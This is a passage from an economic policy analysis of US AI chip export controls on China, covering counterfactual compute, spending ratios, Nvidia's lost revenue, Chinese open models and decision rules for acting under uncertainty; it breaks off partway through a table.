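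Chinese developers have also produced many models for the compute they have. By the count Rhodium Group uses, the United States released 45 notable AI models in 2025, about 1.5 times China's 31, but its compute stock was about five times China's in spring 2026. If skilled people had been the scarcer input, China would probably have released fewer models relative to its compute. The count doesn't measure quality, though, and an engineer who can build a good small model may not know how to keep 100,000 chips working together. Few people in China could have had that experience in 2022, when only about five companies owned even 10,000 A100s. More chips would have let them learn, so a shortage of such engineers would probably have delayed the benefit of unrestricted sales by a year or two rather than prevented it.

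### Money

American technology companies were spending far more than Chinese ones before the controls. In 2021 Alphabet, Google's parent, reported about $25 billion of capital investments and Tencent about $5 billion. Rhodium Group found the same 5-to-1 ratio in data-centre spending by American and Chinese AI firms in 2022 and 2023. This is hard to reconcile with Allen's evidence that Chinese firms had spent nearly as much on data centres as American ones, though his comparison may cover different companies, such as telecoms operators.

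The ratio doubled by 2025 and has since come down. The forecasts below for 2026 and 2027 come from the credit-rating agency Moody's, as reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Moody's covers all capital spending by large technology companies, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with Rhodium Group's.

| Year | Chinese companies | American companies | Ratio |
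|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | | | 5 to 1 |
| 2025 | $65 billion | | 10 to 1 |
| 2026 | $140 billion | More than $785 billion | About 6 to 1 |
| 2027 | $165 billion | Nearly $1 trillion | About 6 to 1 |

The $65 billion for 2025 also comes from Moody's, and the ratio for that year comes from Rhodium Group. Dollar figures overstate the physical gap, because land, construction and cooling cost less in China and local governments subsidise them.

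Tencent's accounts help separate the effect of the controls from the effect of money. In the third quarter of 2025, its capital spending fell by 24 percent from a year earlier to 13 billion yuan, and it said it would miss its target of spending a "low teens" percentage of revenue, according to Trivium China's *Tencent blames chip supply for lower AI spending* (2025). Revenue that quarter was about 192 billion yuan, so capital spending at 13 percent of revenue would have been 25 billion. Executives blamed the supply of AI chips (Dataconomy, 2025).

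| Capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tencent, actual | $1.9 billion |
| Tencent, at 13 percent of revenue | About $3.7 billion |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | More than $10 billion each |

On these figures, the chip shortage roughly halved Tencent's spending. Even if Tencent had met its target, it would have spent little more than a third as much as any of the four American companies. That larger gap comes from differences in revenue, profits and how much each company was willing to risk on AI.

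The national ratios suggest a similar split. If the controls alone caused the ratio of American to Chinese spending to rise from 5:1 to 10:1, Chinese companies would have spent about $130 billion in 2025 without them, instead of $65 billion. The controls probably caused only part of that rise, because American companies had their own reasons to spend more after ChatGPT. Investors rewarded them for spending more, and their profits from advertising, software and shopping could pay for much of it.

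Chinese companies then found much more money while the controls were still in force. ByteDance planned to spend $23 billion in 2026, according to Malik's December 2025 report, *China's Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals*, but later reports put the plan at up to $70 billion. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion), more than six times that of a year before, according to a Chinese business news report, 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026). That increase overstates the growth in Tencent's compute, because equipment was unusually expensive in 2026 and the company was paying some suppliers in advance.

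This spending is beginning to strain the companies. Tencent's capital spending that quarter exceeded its adjusted operating profit of 68 billion yuan, and Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reports that the company expects its finances to improve significantly only from 2028. Alibaba's capital spending in the same quarter was 50.5 billion yuan, and its free cash flow was negative 34.5 billion yuan, meaning that it invested more cash than its operations brought in. It had also raised 80 billion Hong Kong dollars in August by selling new shares, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem. That may have been true of DeepSeek, but money is now a problem for China's largest cloud companies.

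Controls can also reduce spending directly. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in November 2026 that changing rules on compute around the world might lead the company to cut its long-term targets for computing power and investment. A company that cannot buy good chips has less reason to build data centres, so some of the spending gap results from the controls and is not a separate limit.

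How far Chinese budgets would have stretched depends on how many chips China wanted. Colossus cost about $7 billion in hardware, or $35,000 per chip. At that price, the additional chips in three of the earlier scenarios would have cost:

| China's share of Nvidia's output | Additional H100-equivalents | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 26 percent | 1.4 million | $49 billion |
| 35 percent | 2.5 million | $88 billion |
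| 45 percent | 3.8 million | $133 billion |

Newer chips cost less for the same computing power, so these sums are probably too high. Spread over the three and a half years from October 2022 to spring 2026, $49 billion is $14 billion a year. China's large technology companies could have paid that, though it would have been a heavy commitment in 2023. The largest sum is twice what they invested in total in 2025, so they could hardly have paid it without state help.

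The Chinese state is allocating about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) to data centres over five years, Fortune (2026) reports, but domestic companies must supply at least 80 percent of core technologies such as chips. Without the controls, Beijing might have spent some of this money on Nvidia's products. It might also have seen less need for the programme, since private companies could have bought the chips they wanted.

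### Idle data centres

Reports of empty Chinese data centres seem to contradict the idea that China is short of chips. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was unused. ChinaTalk estimated that only about 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment, but this is a rough guess that may be based on the same reports, so it does little to confirm them.

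A country can have idle chips and a chip shortage at the same time. Local governments and inexperienced investors built many small data centres, often far from customers. A developer who needs 30,000 linked chips for a training run can't use thirty sites with 1,000 each. Older or weaker chips may also find no customers even when companies are waiting to buy H200s. The threefold rise in the price of H200 servers is strong evidence that good chips were scarce in 2026, because a general surplus would have pushed prices down.

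Some of the empty capacity may have filled up since. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services grew by 53 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the shortage of advanced chips would slow the training of its next model but that Chinese chips could fully support inference. He was reassuring investors, but such a difference between training and inference would explain how weak chips could sit unused in 2025 and then be used as software improved.

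Idle chips reduce the benefit of free sales less than it seems. If Chinese firms had left the same share of a larger stock unused, they would have had 1.5 times as many chips in use as they did. They might have left fewer idle, because private companies would have chosen chips that their customers wanted. But local governments with easy access to Nvidia's products might have filled their empty buildings with them instead.

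### Ranking the inputs

The inputs rank as follows by how much each changes the estimate of China's AI capacity without chip controls:

1. Chips matter most. Free sales would have raised China's compute to between 1.3 and 1.5 times its actual level, and companies' behaviour in 2025 and 2026 suggests that they would have used much of it.
2. Money comes next, because it limits how far China could have gone beyond that. It makes the 45 percent scenario unlikely, and with it the idea that China would have had more than twice its actual compute.
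3. Talent affects what Chinese firms could have done with the chips more than how many they would have had. Extra chips would also have eased any shortage of skilled people.
4. Energy changes the estimate hardly at all up to 2026, since even two million more chips would have needed only 3 gigawatts.

In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) also ranks compute first, ahead of talent, capital, energy and data. He was arguing for stricter controls, and his main evidence is that Chinese executives complain of chip shortages and that Huawei's chips are far behind Nvidia's. Tencent's missed target is better evidence for his view, because the company had money it could not spend.

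Energy could become a more important limit by 2030. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer will then need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They consider the chips and the money attainable and expect power to be the main constraint. If American companies could not connect all the chips they wanted, more of Nvidia's output would be available to China, which has power to spare, and unrestricted sales would narrow the compute gap much faster. However, training can be spread over several sites, and American data centres are forecast to grow from 52 to 100 gigawatts, which does not suggest that expansion will stop.

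For the years up to 2026, money has the strongest case for ranking above chips as a limit. American firms spent five times as much as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, although Chinese firms could still legally buy the A800 and H800 for much of that time. Free sales would have reduced the American lead in total compute only from about 5:1 to 3:1, and larger American budgets are the obvious explanation for the lead that would have remained. Budgets explain less convincingly what held Chinese companies back, because those companies more than doubled their spending in 2026 once they decided to. They could probably have done so a year or two earlier if they had been free to buy the chips, though by late 2026 Alibaba was already selling shares to keep up.

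## How would AI outside China have differed?

If Chinese companies had bought 1.4 million more H100-equivalents, companies elsewhere might have received fewer, and Nvidia might have earned more. Chinese firms might also have built more data centres abroad and released fewer open models, which anyone can download. The changes in supply and revenue would probably have made the best American models arrive a few weeks earlier or later at most. Data centres and open models matter more to countries that depend on foreign companies for both.

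### Chips taken from other buyers

In late 2026 chipmakers could not meet demand. TSMC saw no sign of weaker demand in October and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. The company had almost 20 factories under construction, but customers kept raising their orders. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

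Memory is just as scarce. SK Hynix warns that the shortage could last through 2030, and long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) even describes SK Hynix and Samsung as sold out until 2029.

While factories are full, every chip for China, even a weakened one, means one fewer for someone else. If China's extra 1.4 million H100-equivalents had all come from other buyers, three quarters of them American as assumed earlier, those buyers would have lost:

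| Location | Actual stock (H100-equivalents) | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 million | 1.05 million | 7 percent |
| Other countries except China | 3.6 million | 0.35 million | 10 percent |

The earlier formula converts the American loss into time:

lag = ln (14.4 ÷ 13.35) ÷ ln 24 = 0.024 years, or about nine days

The loss could have been larger in a single year. In IFP's scenario where China buys 26 percent of Nvidia's output and supply cannot grow, American buyers get 16 percent less new compute in 2026, a loss equivalent to about three weeks of progress. American companies would have noticed the shortage, especially when serving users.

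Even these small losses assume that supply is fixed. The argument fails, or weakens, in several situations:

- Over several years, chipmakers can expand to meet extra Chinese orders.
- Some buyers may lack the electricity or data centres to use more chips. TSMC says it has checked for this, even sending a team to inspect American power supplies and building sites, and still finds that demand exceeds supply.
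- Chinese firms may already be renting the chips. If ByteDance rents a chip in Malaysia, no one else can use it, so moving it to China takes nothing from other customers.
- Demand may fall. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had lost just over half their value since mid-year, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. In a slump, Chinese orders would keep factories busy that would otherwise stand idle.

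Loosening the controls can also use up scarce supply without giving anyone more compute. In November 2026, roughly 600,000 H200s were reported to be sitting unused in storage in Hong Kong. Making them took memory and factory time that could have gone into chips for other customers. They equaled about 3 percent of the world's AI compute as counted that spring.

### Nvidia's lost sales

China provided about 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed AI chips to China, about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion total revenue. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall, because the 26 percent covers all products. For the next quarter, Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion and assumes no sales of data-centre chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*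 (2026).

How much revenue the controls cost Nvidia depends on whether it could have made more chips. If it could, and China had still provided 26 percent of its revenue, Chinese sales would have been:

($115.8 billion − $2.4 billion) × 0.26 ÷ 0.74 = about $40 billion a quarter

A loss of $40 billion a quarter would be $160 billion a year, more than the $140 billion that China's large technology companies were expected to invest in everything in 2026, so the true loss must be well below that. If Nvidia could not have made more chips, it lost little, because it sold the same chips to other customers. It might still have charged higher prices if Chinese companies had also been bidding.

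Supporters of the export controls say they leave more chips for American companies, and critics say they deprive Nvidia of revenue. The larger one of these effects is, the smaller the other will be. If chip supply is fixed, American companies gain chips and Nvidia loses few sales, but if supply can grow easily, Nvidia loses sales and American companies gain no chips. Between these extremes, both effects can occur, but neither can be as large as its advocates suggest.

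Critics worry about lost revenue mainly because it pays for research. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a study for ITIF, estimates that if American chip companies could sell nothing to China, they would lose $77 billion of sales in the first year and spend about $14 billion, or 24 percent, less on R&D. The $14 billion is the lost sales multiplied by 17.7 percent, the share of revenue that the industry spent on R&D in 2024. But the scenario covers every kind of chip, including those in phones and cars, and assumes that the companies cannot sell the same chips elsewhere. It describes Nvidia poorly, since the company's quarterly revenue grew by $59 billion in a year when it sold very little to China.

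Nvidia doesn't appear to be short of money for research either. In the same quarter, its operating expenses, which include R&D, were $9.2 billion, while it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. It could already have tripled its research budget, so with more Chinese revenue it would probably have returned more to shareholders.

### Other American suppliers

Most suppliers fare worse than Nvidia. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American companies with Chinese customers that the US government had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. They compared these suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

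In the 20 days after a listing, a supplier's share price fell on average 2.5 percent more than general market movements would predict. That was a loss of $857 million for the average supplier, or about $130 billion across all 156. A few very large companies can dominate the dollar average, so the total is less certain than the percentage. Relative to the comparison companies, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, and banks charged them more for loans. The suppliers found no replacement customers, at home or in friendly countries, within three years.

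The suppliers also gave up Chinese business that was still legal. They ended more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and started fewer new ones, perhaps because they feared those customers would pass goods on or be listed next. Some of the business went to non-American suppliers of the listed Chinese firms, whose revenue increased.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* seems to contradict this. It compares R&D spending at 30 leading chip companies in the two years before and after each round of controls. Spending rose 68 percent at companies affected by the October 2022 controls and 27 percent at the others. After the US government put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, spending rose about 30 percent in both groups.

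The 68 percent rise in R&D does not show that the controls encouraged research. The 2022 controls affected makers of advanced AI chips or the machines for them, just as ChatGPT set off a rush to buy both. Without the controls, R&D at these companies might have risen by 60 percent or by 90 percent, and the comparison cannot show which. CSIS itself gives the AI boom as a possible explanation. It also chose companies that were in a leading share index in September 2024, so any company that had shrunk enough to drop out is missing.

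*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026), a US Census Bureau paper, studies American companies affected by a 2014 restriction on exports to Russia. The companies became less likely to export the restricted goods there, as intended, but they also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. This suggests that counting only the blocked sales understates the cost to exporters, although Russia in 2014 is a poor guide to the size of that cost for AI chips and China.

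These findings are compatible because they concern different companies and different outcomes. Crosignani and colleagues measured sales, jobs and share prices at companies in many industries, mostly before the AI boom. Those companies could not replace the customers they lost, while Nvidia lost customers but had other buyers waiting for its chips. The findings on investment are closer than those on sales. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending, even at companies that were cutting jobs, and CSIS found no fall in R&D. A world without controls would probably have had richer shareholders and more jobs at some American suppliers, but not noticeably better AI chips.

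### Data centres in other countries

Chinese companies have supplied very little of the world's AI infrastructure outside China. In July 2025, Chris Miller wrote in AI Frontiers that he could find only one announced deal to install Huawei's AI chips abroad. That deal was for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it. At the end of 2025, chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon provided 96 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford University figures in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

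Miller attributes much of this to the controls, saying they kept Huawei from getting enough chips made. A shortage explains why Huawei sold few chips abroad while customers at home were waiting, but is a weaker explanation for the Malaysian failure, since 3,000 chips were only 1.5 percent of even the lowest estimate of Huawei's 2025 output.

If export controls had been lifted only on chips, Huawei would have had no more chips to export than it did. But Chinese cloud companies could have bought Nvidia's chips and rented them out abroad. IFP expects they would have taken some business from American cloud companies. Their budgets would have been much smaller, though, and demand in China was also growing quickly. Countries in Southeast Asia or the Middle East might have had the option of a cheaper Chinese cloud, but it would still have run on American chips.

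Without any controls, Nvidia would probably have kept most foreign markets at least until 2026, though Huawei might have become a serious exporter, competing mainly on price. Huawei could have kept using TSMC's factories and South Korean memory, and it knew how to win customers abroad, having become the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment in 2012. But Nvidia had about 90 percent of the AI chip market in China before October 2022, even though the government there wanted Huawei to succeed. That share may partly reflect Huawei's loss of access to TSMC in 2020, but foreign customers would have had the same reasons as Chinese ones to prefer Nvidia's chips and software. Some governments also already suspected Huawei's telecoms equipment of enabling espionage.

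Southeast Asia might have had fewer data centres without the controls. Chinese firms were renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad in spring 2026. If most of those were outside the United States, they made up more than a quarter of the AI compute outside the United States and China. Chinese companies would probably have put many of these chips in China if they could, since it has plenty of electricity. Malaysia and its neighbours would then have received less investment, but their own AI developers would have lost little, because Chinese customers were using the chips.

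### Did the controls make Chinese models more open?

Some analysts think the controls encouraged Chinese developers to release their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a model. There are two plausible reasons. A developer with too few chips to serve many users can let others run its model on their own hardware. And companies that fear losing access to American technology may prefer models they can keep and adapt.

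Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub made their own copies of software projects related to language models in the weeks around four American policy events, three of them rounds of export controls. The number of copies per project per week rose by 0.143 among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. Copying rose less for software unrelated to language models, so the increase was not just a general rise in activity.

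But Jin and colleagues did not know where the developers were, so they counted activity in the first 18 hours of each day as Chinese and activity in the other six as American. If the times are in Coordinated Universal Time, as GitHub's normally are, the "Chinese" hours include the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. A larger group also tends to show a larger absolute increase, even if both groups grow by the same proportion. More importantly, even a perfect count of who copied software would show only that Chinese developers wanted open software after the controls. It would not explain why Alibaba or DeepSeek gave their models away.

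Chinese support for openness is also older than the controls. Jin and colleagues trace it to a 2015 government strategy called Internet Plus, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 encouraged open-source communities. Companies also had commercial reasons to release their models openly. A free model attracts developers, who find new uses for it, build products around it and may later pay for related services. Google did something similar when it opened its Android phone software. Foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company may also be willing to run a Chinese model on their own computers.

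Western companies have released open models without facing any export controls. Meta published the weights of its Llama models although it had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, and Google and the French company Mistral released open models too. In China, both the companies with the fewest chips and better-supplied ones chose openness. Alibaba, one of the country's largest cloud companies, released more than 100 open models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. It rents out computing power, so it benefits when more people need that power to run its models.

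The controls may have mattered more to smaller developers. Jin and colleagues report that Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) moved from releasing some of their models to a more open strategy. With more chips, the two companies might have earned enough from their own services to keep their best models closed. But they also had to compete for attention with DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models were free. The controls probably gave many Chinese companies another reason to release their models openly, which they would probably have done anyway.

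Whether Chinese developers release their models openly matters outside China because many people there use them. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates. American patents hardly ever mention them, though companies may prefer not to disclose that they use Chinese technology. If Chinese developers had kept their models closed, users elsewhere would have had to rely more on Meta, Google and Mistral. If Chinese developers had still released their models, those users would also have benefited from the extra chips, because the best open models would have been one or two months more advanced.

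## How should the uncertainty affect policy judgements?

A government has to approve or refuse chip sales now, before analysts agree on what would have happened without export controls. Estimates of the compute China would have had without them range from about what it actually had to more than twice as much. This uncertainty is not evidence that the controls have no effect, nor is it a reason to keep them. Yet many people treat it as support for the policy they already prefer. Some critics argue that Washington should drop the controls because nobody has shown that they work, while some supporters argue that it should keep them because nobody has shown that they fail.

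A common statistical habit makes these mistakes more likely. Medical researchers often recommend the existing treatment unless a trial clearly shows that a new one is better. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, objects that this rule ignores how much patients lose when the choice is wrong. Suppose a study found that the controls had delayed Chinese models by two months, give or take three. The result would not be statistically significant, but a five-month delay would fit the data as well as a one-month speed-up. An official who read the result as "no effect" would be replacing the best estimate, two months, with a worse one, zero.

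### False precision

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has long criticised policy analysts for predicting exact results from poorly supported assumptions. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, starts from the premise that drawing conclusions from data always requires assumptions. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions.

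As an example of what he calls "dueling certitudes", Manski cites two American studies of cocaine policy from the 1990s. Researchers at RAND calculated that cutting consumption by 1 percent would cost $34 million if the government paid for treatment and $783 million if it fought production abroad. The Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that fighting the trade near its source would achieve the same cut for a few tens of millions. Politicians on each side quoted the study that supported their position. Manski chaired a National Research Council committee that examined both studies and concluded that neither was a sound basis for policy.

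Public arguments can also go wrong by considering only a policy's benefits or only its costs. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski, 2026) compares two American reports from 2025. The National Academies described the damage from global warming without discussing the cost of cutting emissions, while a group commissioned by the Energy Department stressed the cost and played down the damage. Arguments about chip controls often have the same flaw, with supporters counting the compute China lost and critics counting the revenue Nvidia lost.

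Manski recommends showing how the answer changes as the assumptions get stronger. He and the criminologist Daniel Nagin did this with records of young offenders in Utah. Without assumptions about how judges choose sentences, the data showed little about whether confinement increases reoffending. The data suggest that confining everyone would increase crime if judges choose whatever sentence makes reoffending least likely, but would reduce crime if judges confine only the offenders they consider high-risk.

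The earlier estimates of China's compute can be set out in the same way:

| Assumption | China's compute without the chip controls |
|---|---|
| China buys 15 to 45 percent of Nvidia's output | 1.0 to 2.3 times the actual stock |
| China buys 26 percent | 1.5 times |
| China buys 26 percent, and Nvidia keeps 90 percent of the Chinese market | 1.3 times |

Most analysts could accept the top row, but few would rely heavily on the bottom one. Even the top row depends on ChinaTalk's count of the actual stock being correct.

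Officials can use a range of estimates if they also have a way to choose between policies. The usual objection is that they need one number. Manski repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, that President Lyndon Johnson told an economist who offered him a range, "Ranges are for cattle." But the Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as probabilities since 1996, and British departments must give upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of proposed laws.

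### Three ways to decide

Suppose a government must either restrict chip sales to China or allow them. Let p be the chance that a lead in compute over the next few years proves decisive. Compared with allowing sales, restricting them brings a benefit B if the lead is decisive and a harm C if it is not. The harm could include lost revenue, a stronger Huawei and trade disputes. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) argues that commercial AI chips do not qualify for the security exception in world trade rules.

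A government that maximises expected value multiplies each result by its probability. It should restrict sales if:

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

With B = 10 and C = 3, restricting exports is worthwhile if p is above 3 ÷ 13, or 23 percent. If weak enforcement cuts B to 2, p must be above 3 ÷ 5, or 60 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured B or C.

Leaks weaken the case for controls only if they reduce the benefit by a larger proportion than the harm. If both fell by four fifths, the threshold would still be 23 percent. Some of the harm does fall, because Nvidia loses fewer sales when smugglers can buy its chips through other customers. But Chinese companies look for domestic suppliers because they fear losing access, and easy smuggling removes only part of that fear.

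It is also easy to set B too high by counting the whole value of leading in AI, when the United States might lead even without the controls. B is that value multiplied by the chance that the controls change who leads. If leading is worth 100, B is 10 when the chance is one in ten and 2 when it is one in fifty. The United States would probably have had about three times China's compute even with free chip sales, so someone who values AI leadership enormously could still reasonably choose a low B.

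Expected value requires a figure for p, which no data can supply. The minimax-regret rule avoids this. Regret is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved in the same situation. The government picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest:

| Choice | Regret if the lead is decisive | Regret if it is not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
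| Restrict sales | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Allow sales | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Under this rule, the government should restrict sales. If B is only 2, the largest regret from allowing sales falls to 2, and the government should allow them. A drawback of the rule is that it ignores probabilities, so it gives the same answer whether p is 1 percent or 99 percent. In this example, it is equivalent to assuming that p is 50 percent. Manski therefore suggests it for decisions in which nobody can state believable probabilities.

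The government could reduce its largest regret further by restricting only some sales. Manski shows that a doctor who does not know which of two treatments is better can limit regret by giving each to some patients. Under the same formula, the government would restrict B ÷ (B + C) of sales, or 77 percent, which lowers the largest regret from 3 to 2.3. This assumes that every blocked chip brings the same benefit. If a lead matters only above a certain size, a government that blocks too few chips could incur most of the cost without gaining a decisive lead. Rhodium Group considers a muddled middle course the most likely outcome in Washington, and warns that Beijing would continue its drive for self-reliance anyway.

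Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, starts with a proposed policy and looks for the conditions under which it fails. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. Analysts normally run a computer model thousands of times with different assumptions, but the break-even formula can show the idea with nine:

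| Break-even value of p | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 10 | 9 percent | 23 percent | 33 percent |
| B = 5 | 17 percent | 38 percent | 50 percent |
| B = 2 | 33 percent | 60 percent | 71 percent |

If p is 35 percent, restricting sales is worthwhile in five of the nine cases. That count means little because it depends on which cases the analyst included. It is more useful to know that the other four cases all combine a benefit of 5 or less with a cost of 3 or more. Officials can try to avoid this combination, for example by enforcing the restrictions better or exempting chips that pose little risk. They can also decide in advance which events would make them tighten or loosen the restrictions.

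### What each position assumes

Much of the American debate is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. Rhodium Group calls it the fundamental question whether this will give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. People who disagree about the controls also imagine different worlds without them:

| Position | Belief about the world without controls | Evidence that should weaken it |
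|---|---|---|
| Strict controls now | China would have enough compute to catch up just as AI begins to speed up its own development | Self-improvement brings only gradual gains, or Chinese developers keep pace after losing rented chips |
| Sales to keep China dependent | Chinese companies would go on buying American chips, and Huawei would stay small | Beijing keeps American chips out when Washington allows them |
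| Targeted controls with investment | China would catch up before American investment had paid off | The delay ends before new research and factories produce results |
| Chips are a weak chokepoint | Chinese AI would be about as good and as widely used as it is now | Chinese developers fall behind or limit their services when they lose access to chips |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of strict controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also used the essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. His camp links these demands because it believes the United States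 can safely slow down only if China does too.

The argument depends on compute being China's main weakness. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", but Chinese companies also have smaller budgets. The argument also depends on the length of the delay. If the chip controls have set back the best Chinese models by less than three months, the time gained so far would allow only a short American slowdown. Losing rented chips could set Chinese developers back further, so their releases in the second half of 2027 will be a good test of whether the delay has grown.

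In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Without answers, "decisive" has no clear meaning and nobody can estimate p.

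Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, and David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, want to sell China more chips. According to Rhodium Group, Huang and his allies expect self-improvement to be a normal step in AI development. They argue that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American compute. Nvidia's 90 percent share of the Chinese market before October 2022 supports their argument, but the H200s that Beijing left in Hong Kong weaken it. Emily Harding of CSIS said in EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* that, by November 2026, some American policymakers felt misled by the claim that chip sales would hold back China's industry.

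Even if China became dependent, the United States would gain leverage only if it were willing to cut off supplies. Chips China had already bought would keep working, so a cutoff would take years to have its full effect. A cloud company could end access to rented chips much faster. Someone who wants leverage should therefore prefer renting chips to selling them, as in Rhodium Group's scenario, where a deal sends Chinese demand through large American cloud companies.

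The best-known advocates on both sides have money at stake, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants Chinese customers, but policymakers still need to answer their arguments.

Charles Wessner of CSIS takes a middle position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), arguing that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, so Washington should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, an earlier CSIS paper he wrote with two co-authors, called the controls "at best a short-term palliative".

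The length of the delay matters here too. A chip factory takes years to build and research programmes often take longer, so an extra three months would hardly help. A delay of several years would help, but only the equipment controls seem capable of causing one. Wessner's argument therefore supports the equipment controls more than the chip controls. The argument also depends on Washington making the investments, which it could do with or without export controls.

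Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint. It argues that smuggling makes the controls hard to enforce, that developers increasingly improve AI through better methods, and that success depends more and more on how widely a society uses AI. The point about smuggling is sound. The point about better methods is weaker than it seems, because developers with more chips can use those methods too. The point about widespread use favours the controls, since serving hundreds of millions of people takes many chips. Chatham House would keep the controls and add other measures, such as checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud.

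These camps disagree less about chipmaking equipment, which even critics of the chip controls such as ITIF want to restrict. According to CSIS, the equipment controls are easier to enforce because manufacturers make few machines, and the machines are heavy and difficult to install and maintain, while chips are small and easy to hide. The equipment controls are therefore justified under more of the competing assumptions than the chip controls are. The case for them would be much weaker if China soon produced its own reliable EUV machine.

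### Timing and irreversibility

The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that whether the controls are good policy depends on when AI becomes transformative. If that happens within two or three years, the controls could stop China from using advanced AI on a large scale. If it takes a decade or more, China may have built its own chip industry by then, and the controls will have encouraged it to do so while costing American companies revenue.

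In the break-even example, both p and C depend on when transformative AI is expected to arrive. Someone who expects it soon might choose p = 50 percent and C = 1, which gives restricting sales an expected value of 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. Someone who expects it late might choose p = 10 percent and C = 5, which gives an expected value of 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. Two people can therefore agree on how many chips China would have had without controls and still disagree about whether to restrict sales.

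The date when transformative AI arrives also affects which controls matter. Blocking a shipment of chips reduces the buyer's compute within months, while blocking a lithography machine has no effect until the buyer would have installed it and learned to use it, which takes years. If transformative AI is expected by 2028, new equipment controls would do little, although the refusal to sell EUV machines since 2019 may already have had a large effect. If it is expected in the late 2030s, equipment matters more than this year's chip sales.

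Some export decisions have longer-lasting effects than others. Washington can't recall chips it has let China buy, but their importance fades quickly. A million H100-equivalents were 5 percent of the world's AI compute as counted in spring 2026. If the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the same chips will be about 0.14 percent of it three years later. The importance of a rival chip industry fades much less, because its engineers gain experience and its customers write software for its products. Irreversible chip sales are therefore mainly a worry for people who expect transformative AI soon, while those who expect it later have more reason to worry about a new Chinese chip industry. Chipmaking machines and training for Chinese factories also stay useful longer than chips do, which is another reason to be more careful about selling them.

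A government that expects to learn more can take this into account. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that p is 20 percent, B is 10 and C is 3, and that the government will find out in a year whether the lead is decisive.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Allow sales permanently | 0 |
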